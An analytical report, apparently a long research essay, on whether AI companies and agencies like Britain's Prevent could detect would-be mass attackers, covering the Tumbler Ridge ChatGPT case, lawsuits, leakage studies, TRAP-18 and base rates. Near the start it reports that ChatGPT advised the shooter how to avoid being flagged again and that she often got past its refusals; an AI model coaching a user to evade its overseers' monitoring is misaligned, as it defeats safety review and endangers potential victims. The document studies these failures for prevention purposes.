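A ban can also make the person more careful. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* says the company may send users the details of its decision and the reasons for it. This is fair to users who were misjudged and want to appeal, but it also tells users with bad intentions that the company has noticed them. They can then move to another company's chatbot or run a model on their own computer.

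Van Rootselaar returned to ChatGPT on a second account and, according to Follman's reporting, told the chatbot what had happened to the first. It explained why OpenAI had flagged the earlier material and advised her on how to avoid being flagged again. It sometimes refused her requests, but she often got past the refusals. Her last exchanges, on the day of the attack, were about earlier school shootings.

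If this is accurate, she wrote to the chatbot that she was a repeat violator, so OpenAI's system for finding such users did not need to match a device or a payment card. Many harmless people complain to a chatbot about a ban, so that remark alone would prove little. Far fewer are likely to describe a ban for violent content and then ask for more of it.

Linking Van Rootselaar's two accounts would have changed how a reviewer read everything else, because OpenAI considers past and repeated violations when it decides how to respond. The reviewer would have seen that she had returned to the same subject after a ban. Without the link, she looked like a first-time misuser, even though OpenAI already had her history in the closed account.

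The second account is therefore a more realistic test of the new procedures than the first. She used it until the day of the shooting, by which time OpenAI had probably begun revising its criteria. Looser referral criteria help only if a reviewer sees the conversation, and Follman has not been able to find out whether OpenAI's systems ever flagged the second account. If they did, OpenAI had a second chance to call the police. Otherwise, the weak point by February was detection and account-linking, which no change to the referral threshold could have made up for.

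### The lawsuits and the inquest

Victims' families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI and Altman in California in April 2026. School staff and students filed 30 more in September, seeking all of the company's internal documents on its decision not to inform the police (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, 2026). British Columbia sued on 21 September. By November there were 41 suits (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on whether the allegations are true.

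McIntyre reported that the plaintiffs allege two OpenAI reviewers saw Van Rootselaar as a credible threat to other people's safety and advised telling Canadian authorities. The province makes a similar claim in its own suit, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026). Some of the suits also blame the company's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, for rejecting such recommendations. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies this.

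If the allegations are true, trained reviewers thought the case already met the old standard and managers overruled them. The main problem was then who made the decision, and more flexible criteria would not necessarily prevent a repeat, because managers could overrule reviewers under those too. If the company's version is correct, staff applied the rule as it stood and the rule was too narrow.

OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia. Its lawyers wrote in motions that the shooting involved the province's police, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026). The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account worked in California.

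In November the company added that it had no duty to warn the police, and that the First Amendment's free speech protections cover conversations with chatbots as they do books and video games. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, had relied on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. He argued that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI's lawyers answered that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. Whatever its legal merits, the comparison is an imperfect guide to detection, because a therapist can ask a patient about guns and judge the reply in person, while OpenAI's reviewers work from a record of what the user chose to type.

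Outsiders have had little chance to check the company's account of the conversations. OpenAI refused British Columbia's request for them, according to the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma. The RCMP said every company it had asked for information had complied, but it has not published what it received. Solomon's office said he had not known of the specific conversations before they appeared in Mother Jones in September. He therefore had to trust O'Leary when she told him in February that OpenAI would now refer the account. OpenAI also asked the court to keep thousands of messages sealed and lost, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*.

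British Columbia's chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, ordered an inquest into the shooting on 3 March 2026. A jury of five to seven people will hear evidence in public and make recommendations, according to the BC Coroners Service's *Chief coroner's statement on Tumbler Ridge* (2026). The date will be set after the investigation. CFJC Today reported in *Focus on mental health, public safety at inquest into Tumbler Ridge* that the inquest will consider how people in northern and rural communities get mental health support, and JURIST reported in *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) that it will consider what part AI played. Baidwan said the inquest's purpose is not to find fault. The jury could still ask what the police would have done if OpenAI had called them in June 2025, given what they already had on file.

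## What studies of lone attackers found, and how common the warning signs are

To judge Van Rootselaar's first account, OpenAI's reviewers needed some idea of how often people who write about mass killing go on to attempt it. Nobody has published such a figure. Researchers have mostly started with people who attacked and counted what they had said and done beforehand. These counts help to estimate the sensitivity of a warning sign but not its false-positive rate, because the samples contain no harmless people.

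### Four samples of attackers

In *Bombing Alone*, Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014) examined 119 lone-actor terrorists, including some whose plots never became attacks. They found no uniform profile, and few of the attacks or plots were sudden or impulsive.

The FBI has published two studies. The first, *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018), used police files on 63 people who opened fire in public places in the United States between 2000 and 2013. It left out shootings that grew out of a sudden fight. Two researchers independently coded each case on 104 variables, from money troubles to where the gun came from. The second study, summarised in the Department of Justice's *Lone Offender* (2019), covers 52 lone terrorist attacks in the United States between 1972 and 2015. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reported that all 52 attackers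 were men and that the FBI drew on case files, police reports, academic research and the news media.

*Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) focused on leakage by the 170 people who carried out 168 mass public shootings, each with at least four deaths, in the United States between 1966 and 2019. The data came from public sources such as diaries, court transcripts and news stories.

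None of these samples is representative of all attackers. Silver and colleagues studied only the 63 of 160 shootings whose files had enough background material. Those 63 attacks killed more people on average than the other 97 and more often took place in schools or houses of worship. Peterson and colleagues could count only what became public, so they may have missed threats that a relative heard and never mentioned.

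### What attackers told other people

In Peterson and colleagues' sample, 79 of the 170 shooters (46.5%) leaked an intent to do harm. Of these, 44 spoke only of violence in general and 35 threatened a shooting, so about one shooter in five disclosed the kind of attack that followed. Silver and colleagues found leakage in 35 of their 63 cases (56%), but they used a wider definition that included hints, boasts and writings such as journals.

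The figures for terrorists vary more. Gill and colleagues found that other people generally knew about the offender's grievance, ideology or intent beforehand. Family or friends knew of a specific intent in 64% of cases, and somebody knew details of the preparations in 58%. The security news site HSToday reports that in the FBI's 2019 study, at least one person knew of the attacker's planning or preparation in only a quarter of cases.

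Foiled plots probably account for part of the gap. People who talk about their plans are easier to catch, so a sample that includes those who were caught will contain more talkers. The lower American figure is therefore the better guide to attackers whom nobody stops. British police data fit this explanation. Gill, Corner and colleagues, in *What do closed source data tell us about lone-actor terrorist behaviour?*, studied 49 people who carried out or planned lone attacks in the United Kingdom between 1995 and 2015. In 63.3% of cases, police could identify a bystander to the planning or preparation, usually someone who had seen something worrying without knowing the plan.

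Young attackers leaked far more often than older ones. In Peterson and colleagues' sample, 18 of the 21 shooters aged 20 or under leaked, compared with 61 of the 149 older ones. Silver and colleagues found that seven of eight shooters under 18 leaked, as did about half of the adults. Both studies included few young shooters, but their results agree, so a detector that relies on leakage would probably work better for teenagers than for a man of Livelsberger's age.

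A company that reads only text could not have seen most of this leakage. Of Peterson and colleagues' 79 leakers, 52 told someone in person and 10 did so online. The online leakers make up only 6% of all the shooters, although many of the shootings happened before most people had the internet. Ideology may also affect where attackers leak. *Lone-Actor Terrorism* (2016), from the British defence think tank RUSI, found that right-wing attackers were more likely to post telling remarks online, where 41% of their leakage occurred. That figure is a share of pieces of leakage rather than of people, so a few prolific posters could account for much of it.

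Leakage also tends to lack the details that a strict referral rule requires. In Silver and colleagues' study, 40 of the 63 shooters had a particular person or group in mind, and 16 of those 40 leaked an intent to harm that target. A rule requiring a named target would have excluded the other 47 shooters, even if someone had reported everything they leaked.

Peterson and colleagues also tested two explanations of why attackers leak. If leakage is a bid for fame, it should be more common among shooters with traits such as a fame-seeking motive or an interest in earlier massacres. If it is a cry for help, it should be more common among those in despair. The odds of leaking were seven times as high among shooters who had received counselling (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 24.8), and nearly four times as high among those who had been suicidal before the attack. None of the fame-seeking factors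 had a clear association with leaking. The original table mistakenly gave an odds ratio of 11.9 for a fame-seeking motive. *Errors in Table* (2022) corrected it to 0.3, with a confidence interval that included no effect.

The result favours the cry-for-help explanation, but it could also arise because people in counselling have more conversations about their state of mind and leave more records of them. Counsellors' notes can't explain much of the difference, since only three shooters leaked to a mental health professional, while far more leaked to wives, girlfriends and colleagues.

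### Criminal records, planning and bystanders

Most of the adult shooters in Silver and colleagues' study had no criminal conviction. Nineteen (35%) did, often for something like drunk driving or theft, and very few had been convicted of violence. The FBI also looked for abusive or violent conduct that had never led to a criminal charge, and found a history of abusive, harassing or oppressive behaviour in 62% of all 63 cases. WaterISAC's *FBI Report on Lone Offender Terrorism* (2019), a notice from a security network for water utilities, reported similar findings for lone terrorists, with earlier hostile or aggressive behaviour in 83% of cases. A first-time misuser with a clean record would therefore not be unusual among attackers, and people who know him may have a very different impression of him from an investigator who only checks his record.

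Of the 34 shooters whose planning time Silver and colleagues could estimate, 26 (77%) had planned for a week or longer. Preparation, which the FBI defined as obtaining the means for the attack, was often shorter. Of the shooters whose preparation time was known, 46% took a week or more. The five days between Livelsberger's chats and the explosion were thus fairly typical of preparation, and would leave a company little time for several rounds of review.

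Many shooters also had little to look up, since 35% already owned the gun and 73% attacked a place they had some connection with, commonly a workplace or school. The FBI confirmed that the shooter had researched the site in only 10% of cases and earlier attacks in 21%, though it suspected the second figure was too low because investigators could not tell in nearly half the cases. Even so, a person who shoots his former colleagues with his own gun may have no practical need for a chatbot. Bomb-making requires more study. In the British police data, 81.6% of the lone actors had learned from online sources, and investigators found bomb-making manuals at the homes of 71.4%.

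People close to the shooter were most likely to notice that something was wrong. Schoolmates noticed in 92% of cases involving students, partners in 87% of those where the shooter was in a relationship, and family members in 68% of all cases. An online acquaintance noticed in only 10%. The most common response, in 83% of cases, was to speak to the shooter directly. In 41%, someone reported worrying behaviour to the police, but Silver and colleagues found no case of a bystander reporting leakage.

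Silver and colleagues called this finding troubling and suggested that people were afraid of overreacting. The way they chose the sample probably contributed to the finding too. If a friend reports a threat and the police take the person's guns away, there may be no shooting and so no case to study. The finding shows that unreported leakage preceded many attacks, but it can't show how often people report leakage or how often reports prevent attacks. Silver and colleagues wanted future studies to include people whose attacks had been disrupted, and people who looked worrying but never intended harm.

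Hindsight affects the other figures too. When investigators asked relatives what they had noticed, the relatives already knew about the shooting, so a quarrel with a supervisor that nobody would otherwise have mentioned becomes a warning sign. The FBI warned readers not to use the behaviours as a checklist or treat them as predictions.

*Cumulative and co-occurring strains among mass public shooting perpetrators* covers 175 American shooters from 1999 to 2024, so it is more up to date than the FBI's work. However, it includes only shooters with confirmed leakage or other warning behaviours. It can therefore describe the lives of shooters who gave some warning, but it can't estimate what share of all shooters gave warning.

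### The TRAP-18 checklist

Threat assessors need a way to combine signs like these when assessing one person. One of the better-studied tools for this is the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18), which the psychologist J. Reid Meloy developed for possible lone-actor terrorists. *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* (Guldimann and Meloy, 2020) describes its 18 indicators, which an assessor marks as present or absent.

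Eight are warning behaviours, changes that may mean an attack is getting closer:

- Pathway is research, planning or preparation for an attack, or carrying it out.
- Fixation is a growing, unhealthy preoccupation with a person or cause, while work and relationships deteriorate.
- Identification is seeing oneself as a warrior, as the agent of a cause or as the successor of earlier attackers.
- Novel aggression is a first act of violence, apparently unrelated to the plan, by which people often test whether they are capable of it.
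- An energy burst is an increase in activities related to the target, however innocent each of them is.
- Leakage has its usual meaning.
- Last resort is a sign of desperation, in which the person feels that he must act violently and soon.
- A directly communicated threat goes to the target or the police.

The other ten are longer-term characteristics. Three concern a person's outlook: a personal grievance combined with moral outrage, an ideology that justifies violence, and thinking that becomes more rigid and contemptuous. Four concern failure and isolation: a thwarted career, rejection by a group, having no lasting sexual relationship, and dependence on an online community. The last three are mental disorder, earlier criminal violence, and unusual creativity in tactics.

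The TRAP-18 has no total score above which a person counts as dangerous. If an assessor finds only longer-term characteristics, the usual advice is to keep the case under review. A single warning behaviour calls for active management, which can mean interviewing the person and his family, checking records and following his social media. Guldimann and Meloy would also consider active management for someone with a grievance, an ideology and changed thinking, even without a warning behaviour. They describe the rule that one warning behaviour is enough for active management as a hypothesis.

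Assessors applied the indicators consistently in a study of 22 European terrorists, with an average agreement of 0.895 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. In a study of 111 lone-actor terrorists, 70% had at least half of the indicators, and at least 77% showed each of pathway, fixation, identification and leakage. Neither study included people who had not taken up terrorism, so the high percentages don't show that the indicators are more common among terrorists than among other people.

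Three comparisons are more informative. The first is between 67 lone actors who carried out their attacks and 44 whom the authorities stopped. Pathway behaviour was detectable in 72% of the completed attacks and 93% of the foiled ones. The figure for foiled attacks is presumably higher because the police stopped people whose planning they had found out about.

The second comparison, by researchers independent of Meloy, covered 58 members of an American anti-government movement, 30 of them violent and 28 guilty only of non-violent crimes. Classifying them by their number of TRAP-18 indicators was correct for 75.9%, compared with 52% if everyone had been classified as violent. However, about half of this group was violent, whereas attackers are extremely rare among chatbot users.

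In the third study, Meloy and colleagues compared 33 attackers with 23 people whom the authorities had worried about and managed successfully. Four warning behaviours (pathway, identification, energy burst and last resort) were more common among the attackers, while direct threats were less common. Leakage did not distinguish the two groups, perhaps because it is often what brings someone to the authorities' attention. This suggests that a sign can be good for picking people out of the general population but much less useful for ranking those already under review.

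*Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (2025), a systematic review, covered the TRAP-18 and five other tools. Six studies examined how well the TRAP-18's indicators matched later violence, and the other tools had no such studies. All six started with known outcomes and looked back, whereas a real test of prediction would assess people first and then wait to see what they did. The review concluded that none of the six "provided evidence of true predictive validity". It also criticised the comparison of completed with foiled attacks for mixing up the attacker's intentions with the work of the police.

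Retrospective case studies have the same weakness. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* (Amman, Kupper and Meloy, 2026) found 72% of the TRAP-18's indicators in the Pittsburgh attacker, including four warning behaviours, although his only clear leakage came about a minute before he attacked. The assessors knew what he had done and could search his whole life for matching facts. The case still shows that a person can fit most of the checklist but state his intent explicitly only when there is almost no time left to act on it.

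### How common the signs are in everyone else

Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues (2020) set out to supply the missing comparison group in *The Base Rate Study*. They recruited 2,108 people aged 18 to 50 in Britain, the United States and Western Europe through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They turned items from a codebook on lone-actor terrorists into survey questions about the participants' own lives, then compared the answers with data on 125 terrorists who had attacked or planned to attack alone between 1990 and 2015.

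People may not admit to sensitive things, so the researchers tried two methods. They asked 706 participants direct questions. The others saw lists of statements and reported only how many applied to them. Some lists contained one extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the groups' average counts should have shown what share of people it applied to. But for 17 of the 25 sensitive items, the longer list produced a lower average, which implies an impossible negative share. The estimate for contact with extremists online was −40.3%. The researchers therefore used the direct answers.

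These answers show how ordinary some alarming behaviour is. Among the people asked directly:

- 19.6% had engaged with an extremist group's propaganda.
- 12.8% had expressed a desire to hurt others.
- 11.9% had engaged with propaganda by lone-actor terrorists, such as manifestos.
- 10.9% had interacted with extremists online.
- 7.1% had searched online for extremist material.
- 3.3% had access to a stockpile of weapons.

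Lone-actor terrorists were more likely to have a criminal conviction, a diagnosed mental disorder, military experience or a history of substance abuse, and to have expressed a desire to hurt others. But the study found no reliable difference in whether they had engaged with other lone attackers' propaganda or with material about such attackers, though both might look especially suspicious in a chat log. If that is right, reading a manifesto has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and a company that flagged users for it would learn almost nothing about who was dangerous.

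Ordinary people even reported more stress, with an average of 5.3 of the less sensitive situational indicators, such as money problems or being ignored by someone important, against 3.2 for the terrorists. Much of this difference probably comes from how the data were collected. Clemmow and colleagues used news stories and court documents for the terrorists, and journalists seldom record that somebody broke a promise to a future attacker. When the sources didn't mention a behaviour, the researchers generally had to treat it as absent. This makes attackers look less distinctive than they are, while survey participants who hide embarrassing facts have the opposite effect. The survey sample was also not representative.

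In the British police data of Gill and colleagues, 73.5% of lone actors had expressed a desire to hurt others, compared with 12.8% of the survey participants. This gives a rough likelihood ratio of about 5.7. The real ratio could be quite different, because the police had investigated their subjects thoroughly and the survey participants may have been thinking of a remark made in anger years earlier.

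Silver and colleagues' figures imply that 21 of the 63 shooters (33%) had suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide in the year before the attack. They cite a national survey in which 4% of people had serious thoughts of suicide in 2015. The shooters' rate was therefore about 8 times as high, or 15 times if the 28 shooters with no information either way are left out. This is a fairly strong warning sign by the standards of the field, but millions of Americans who are no danger to others also have suicidal thoughts.

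The same method also applies to a clean record. About 65% of the adult shooters the FBI studied had no conviction, compared with 97.4% of the survey participants, so a clean record multiplies the odds by roughly 0.67. Convictions are probably more common among American adults in general than on Prolific, which would put the true figure closer to 1.

An illustrative example shows how far a good sign can take an investigator. Suppose that one user in 10 million is planning an attack, and that 60% of attackers but only 5% of other people show a certain sign:

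likelihood ratio = 0.60 / 0.05 = 12

posterior odds = (1 / 10,000,000) × 12 ≈ 1 / 830,000

The user is now 12 times more likely to be planning an attack but is still almost certainly harmless, so a company that searched millions of accounts for this sign would mostly find false alarms. The sign would be far more useful to a school counsellor who already had other reasons to worry about a particular student, because the odds that the student was planning an attack would be much higher to begin with.

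Combinations of factors look more promising than single ones. Clemmow and colleagues concluded that no single factor could easily separate terrorists from everyone else, but the terrorists had an average of 1.6 of the sensitive situational indicators, compared with 0.1 for the public. Guldimann and Meloy summarise a further analysis of the 33 attackers and 23 managed subjects, in which warning behaviours tended to occur together among the attackers but not among the others. If that holds in larger samples, two warning behaviours in one person would be stronger evidence than multiplying their separate likelihood ratios suggests. The study had only 56 people, so this is still just a possibility.

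### Which signs could appear in a chat

A company that reads conversations can look for only some of the warning behaviours. The table sorts them using Guldimann and Meloy's definitions. The placements are judgements about what a user could type, because the studies of the TRAP-18 did not test it on chatbot conversations.

| Warning behaviour | Where it could appear | What the company could see |
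|---|---|---|
| Pathway | A single chat | Questions about weapons, places or methods, but purchases and visits only if the user mentions them |
| Leakage | A single chat | A statement of intent, if telling a chatbot counts as telling someone |
| Last resort | A single chat | Remarks that violence is the only option left, or that time is running out |
| Identification | A single chat, though more clearly over many | Praise for earlier attackers, and later a wish to be one of them |
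| Fixation | Only over many chats | The same person or cause coming up more and more often |
| Energy burst | Only over many chats | A rise in activity, which the company can recognise only by comparison with earlier use |
| Novel aggression | Only offline | Nothing, unless the user describes the violent act |
| Directly communicated threat | Only offline | At most a draft, because the threat itself goes to the target or the police |

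Someone who uses a chatbot once could therefore show four of the eight behaviours. Three of those four (pathway, identification and last resort) were among the behaviours that distinguished attackers from managed subjects, so a single conversation could contain useful evidence. But assessors usually code pathway behaviour from something the person did, whereas a question about guns could come from someone planning an attack, writing a novel or preparing for a hunting trip. Last resort is easily confused with suicidal despair that threatens only the user.

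Some longer-term characteristics could also come up in one conversation. A user may describe losing a job, being lonely or hating the government, but these are common complaints. Detecting a change in thinking or emotion requires observations from at least two points in time, and for a first-time misuser with a new account, the company has only the later one.

The TRAP-18's emphasis on ideology also makes it a poor fit for people with private motives. In Silver and colleagues' study, the main grievance was ideology or extremism in two of the 63 cases, mistreatment by another person, real or imagined, in 21, and trouble at work in 10. A classifier trained to recognise extremist language could do well on the terrorist samples and still miss most people with personal grievances, whose messages might read like ordinary complaints about a divorce or an unfair boss.

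The Swedish Defence Research Agency has tried to detect some of the warning behaviours in text with the Profile Risk Assessment Tool, which looks for linguistic markers in lone actors' written communication. Attackers often leave material to analyse. WaterISAC reported that 96% of the lone terrorists the FBI studied had made writings or videos for others to see. But people who write manifestos and posts have an audience in mind and usually explain themselves, while a person asking a chatbot for help need not explain anything.

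### Disclosure to chatbots

The leakage studies measured what attackers told people or wrote where people might find it. We don't know whether attackers tell chatbots more or less. We can't tell from the published cases, because the police and journalists examined the chats after an attack. The cases also differ. Livelsberger's published questions gave no motive, while Van Rootselaar reportedly wrote long fantasies about mass killing.

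*Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), a report from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, comes closest to addressing the question. The researchers argue that chatbots let users share grievances in private, sustained conversations with nobody else there to object. They sent 10 chatbots and AI companions scripted prompts that expressed antisemitism, misogyny or hatred of migrants and moved toward real-world action, then rated about 1,800 replies. On a scale from one to five, the average risk of the mainstream models' replies rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end, and the safeguards did not become much stronger as the prompts grew more extreme.

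These results are evidence about chatbots' behaviour. Because the researchers wrote the grievances themselves, the results don't show how often real users disclose such things, let alone how often future attackers do. They do make it plausible that a user who shares violent ideas will often get a reply that keeps the conversation going, which would give a company more text to judge but could also make the user worse.

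Disclosure to chatbots could be more or less common than the disclosure found in the older studies. A chatbot is available at any hour, and a user who is ashamed of his thoughts may find it easier to tell a chatbot than a friend. If leakage is mainly a cry for help, as Peterson and colleagues believe, some of it may now go to chatbots. But a person who wants to frighten his ex-wife gains nothing by telling a chatbot, and someone who only needs a fact has no reason to say why he wants it.

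Other people could also know less if attackers confide in chatbots instead of people. When a teenager told a classmate, the classmate knew him and could tell an adult, though many kept quiet. If he tells only a chatbot, the company may be the only one able to raise the alarm, and it may not know things the classmate might, such as whether he has been giving away his belongings or has access to his father's guns.

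## The Southport attacker and Britain's Prevent programme

Teachers in Britain who think a pupil may become violent often report him to Prevent, a government programme that tries to stop people from becoming terrorists or supporting terrorism. Schools referred Axel Rudakubana to Prevent three times between December 2019 and April 2021, and each time the police closed the case because they saw no terrorism concern. On 29 July 2024, when he was 17, he attacked a children's dance class in Southport, north-west England, with a knife. He killed three girls, aged six, seven and nine, and injured eight other children and two adults.

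His case matters to AI companies because it shows how a screening system designed to look for one kind of motive can handle a dangerous person with a different motive.

### How a referral moves through Prevent

Since 2015, schools, universities, health services, local authorities, prisons and the police have had a legal duty to help prevent terrorism. According to the Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026), a worried teacher should first talk to the school's safeguarding lead, then send the police a referral form if still worried. Relatives and members of the public can also make referrals.

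Specialist police officers assess how susceptible the person referred is to radicalisation and whether he might commit or support terrorism. They can close the case, perhaps suggesting another service, or send it to a Channel panel, which the local authority chairs and which may include police, social workers, teachers and mental health staff. The panel can offer mentoring, theological guidance or help with education and careers. Accepting this help is voluntary, and a child needs a parent's consent. The police can also manage a case themselves if it is unsuitable for Channel but still worrying.

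An internal Home Office review lists six decision points, from the teacher's first worry to the panel's closure of the case. A case must pass five of them before the person gets any support. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the five passes on 80% of the dangerous people who reach it. If the mistakes are independent, only 33% (0.8⁵) will get support, even though no single stage looks especially bad.

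Most Prevent referrals end before a panel considers them. Since 2015, according to the Home Office's *Response to Lord Anderson's 'Lessons for Prevent' Report* (2026), the police have assessed more than 66,000 referrals, panels have considered more than 12,850 cases, and over 5,700 people have accepted support, about one for every 12 referrals.

### The three referrals

The Home Office's *Prevent learning review* (2025) reconstructs what the police did with each referral. The reviewer worked from police records and did not interview the officers, so their reasons are known only from their notes.

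A teacher at Rudakubana's new school made the first referral on 5 December 2019, when he was 13. His previous school had excluded him for carrying a knife, and he admitted having taken one there ten times. At the new school he had looked up American school shootings during a computing lesson and asked for a picture of a severed head. Within a week of the referral, police arrested him for attacking a pupil at his old school with a hockey stick while carrying a knife. Officers also noted a possible "hit list" of three people and a remark that a terrorist attack, probably the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, was a good thing.

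The officers kept the case open to visit him and find out, among other things, whether he had an extremist ideology. On 3 January 2020 he told them that a link in a news article had led him to the school shootings. The reviewer thought this explanation lacked credibility. The officers heard no extremist views and closed the case on 31 January, writing that he was extremely vulnerable but that other agencies were already involved. There is no record that they received his search history from the school or the results from the devices the police had seized.

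In February 2021 a pupil showed a teacher social media posts by Rudakubana about the former Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi and said they might be a sign of radicalisation. An officer emailed the school to ask about other concerns, searched for the account but could not find it, and recommended closing the case. The police had entered the surname with a different spelling, and the supervisor who approved the closure could not find the first file. The new assessment recorded no evident grievance, intent or capability, although the 2019 assessment had described an assault and access to weapons. Rudakubana must have looked to the supervisor much like a newcomer, as Van Rootselaar did on her second ChatGPT account.

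The third referral came on 26 April 2021, after a teacher noticed a search for "London Bomb" on his screen and found him passionately interested in the IRA, MI5 and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. This time an officer considered all three referrals together, but suggested the latest might be a "knee jerk" reaction by the school. The assessment, which reused parts of the February form, treated his interest in world news as a trait of autism. The police closed the case on 10 May because they saw no terrorist concern and he was waiting for a specialist education plan.

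### Ideology, procedure and responsibility

The Home Office reviewer found that the officers had largely followed the policies of the time but should have sent the case to Channel. The reviewer thought the "emphasis on ideology created a gap" that a highly vulnerable boy could fall through. The Independent reported that the security minister, Dan Jarvis, gave MPs the same explanation when the review came out in February 2025.

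However, the written rules were already broader than the officers' decisions. In June 2019, the Home Office and the police told Prevent staff to consider people "obsessed with massacre, or extreme or mass violence", even if they had no particular group in mind. This description fitted Rudakubana quite well, and the officers had it more than five months before the first referral. Adding a category to the guidance may therefore achieve little if assessors still look for an ideology first.

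A technical label probably made matters worse. Police intelligence staff used "CT/DE relevant" (counter-terrorism and domestic extremism) to decide whether to store information in a particular database. The Prevent officers repeatedly cited a lack of CT/DE relevance or concern when they closed the cases, and the reviewer thought they might have misunderstood the label. An AI company could make a similar mistake if its staff took a low score from a terrorist-content classifier to mean that a user was harmless.

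The Southport Inquiry (2026), chaired by the retired judge Sir Adrian Fulford, put less weight on ideology. Fulford agreed that the police should have referred Rudakubana to Channel all three times, given what they ought to have known. But his most important conclusion was that no agency took responsibility for the danger Rudakubana posed to others. Child protection services dealt mainly with harm to the child, and family support services with parenting. Prevent came closest to a suitable system, but Fulford did not consider it a perfect fit. He also criticised poor information sharing, the use of autism to excuse violent behaviour, the failure to oversee what Rudakubana did online, and his parents' conduct.

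Referring him to Channel might not have been enough, because his parents would have had to consent. According to the Home Office's *Government Response to Phase 1 of the Southport Inquiry* (2026), the agencies did not take proper account of the parents' unwillingness to cooperate. A panel would at least have brought the police, social workers and mental health staff together to look at the whole file.

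An article in Middle East Eye argues that there is no evidence Prevent dropped Rudakubana because he lacked an ideology. The misspelt names and unfinished enquiries support part of this argument, since they would have been mistakes in any kind of case. But the officers wrote that they were visiting him partly to look for an ideology, and they closed the case soon after finding none. These mistakes and the focus on ideology may also have reinforced each other, because an officer who thinks a case belongs to another service has less reason to follow up on a missing search history.

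Two other attacks help distinguish between these explanations. *The Prevent Counter-Terrorism Strategy After Southport* reports that someone had proposed referring the 2021 Plymouth murderer to Prevent, but officials decided he was not a terrorism risk because he had no clear ideological motive. This looks like the same failure. But Prevent had also dealt with Ali Harbi Ali, who murdered the MP David Amess in 2021. *Lessons for Prevent* (Anderson, 2025) describes that murder as carefully planned, Islamist-inspired terrorism. Ali fitted the expected profile, so Prevent can fail even when someone has a recognised ideology.

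### A long history and no profile

Unlike a first-time misuser with a clean record, Rudakubana had criminal convictions and three Prevent referrals by 2024, and two schools, the police, social workers and mental health services all knew about his behaviour. He had carried a knife on a bus in March 2022. The agencies had far more evidence about him than OpenAI could have had about Livelsberger, but his motives did not match those the assessors expected.

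Cases with no history therefore need different remedies from cases with no profile. Better record-keeping would have helped the supervisor who could not find Rudakubana's first file, but it cannot help a company dealing with a new user with no past activity. Sorting people by motive can cause problems in both kinds of case, since few of the active shooters the FBI studied had a mainly ideological grievance.

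Motive can matter again after a company makes a referral. If the company told British police about a teenager who fantasised about a school massacre, the police might well send the case to Prevent. Fulford found that worries about Rudakubana's danger to others had no proper "destination", and a chatbot company's report could have the same problem.

### What wider criteria cost

In the year to September 2025, Prevent received a record 10,293 referrals, concerning 9,957 people, according to STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high*. The total was 39% higher than a year earlier. Officials identified no ideology in 56% of referrals. Another 818 referrals, or 8%, fell into a separate category, fascination with extreme violence or mass-casualty attacks.

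Channel adopted 18% of referrals as cases for support, nearly double the previous year's share, according to Bro Radio's *Record number of referrals to counter-terror programme as cases surge*. The rate for people with no identified ideology was only 7%, according to ASIS International. They made up more than half of referrals but 23% of adopted cases, which implies that panels adopted roughly 30% of the other referrals.

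The 7% figure reflects officials' decisions to adopt cases, which don't prove that someone was dangerous, so it is not a positive predictive value. Perhaps people without an ideology pose less risk of terrorism. Officials may also still be giving too much weight to the missing ideology. The figures can't separate these explanations, because someone like Rudakubana would be counted as a referral that did not need Channel's support.

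The workload from broader criteria depends heavily on how broad they are. The National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026) counts 159 Channel panels in England and Wales. If they adopted all 818 people referred for a fascination with violence, each panel would have about five such cases a year. Adopting everyone with no identified ideology would add about 5,400 cases, or 34 per panel, and nearly quadruple the number of people Channel adopts. Even if ten of those people would otherwise have tried to kill someone, which is an invented and probably high number, panels would be supporting hundreds of harmless people for each of the ten.

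That might be acceptable if the support is helpful and voluntary. But new criteria also change what people report. A witness told a UK Parliament committee that referrals had surged after the Southport attack and new guidance on violence, and that pressure to monitor pupils made teachers anxious. About one in eight people in the base-rate survey had expressed a desire to hurt others, so anxious teachers would have many pupils to refer.

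Prevent is already under strain. The National Audit Office found evidence that Prevent helps the people it supports, but warned in November 2026 that the growing number of borderline cases made inconsistent decisions more likely. The office could not reach a normal judgement on value for money because it is hard to prove that Prevent reduces terrorism.

The Children's Commissioner for England's *Violence-fixated children referred to Prevent, and then sent back again* (2026) reported that 71% of referrals involving children in 2024–25 had no clear ideology. At least 65% of the children referred by schools and colleges ended up back with their schools, and 93% of those had received no support from Prevent. A false alarm can therefore take up police time while a troubled child waits for help from somebody else.

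Reviewing repeat referrals more closely would take fewer resources. According to the Children's Commissioner for England, 1,136 children were referred to Prevent at least twice between April 2016 and March 2025, 9% of all children referred. That is about 126 a year, few enough to review carefully. The police now need a senior officer's approval to close a repeat case, whatever the person's ideology. This rule would have applied to Rudakubana's second and third referrals, but it doesn't help with people who have never been reported before.

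### Broadening Prevent or building a separate route

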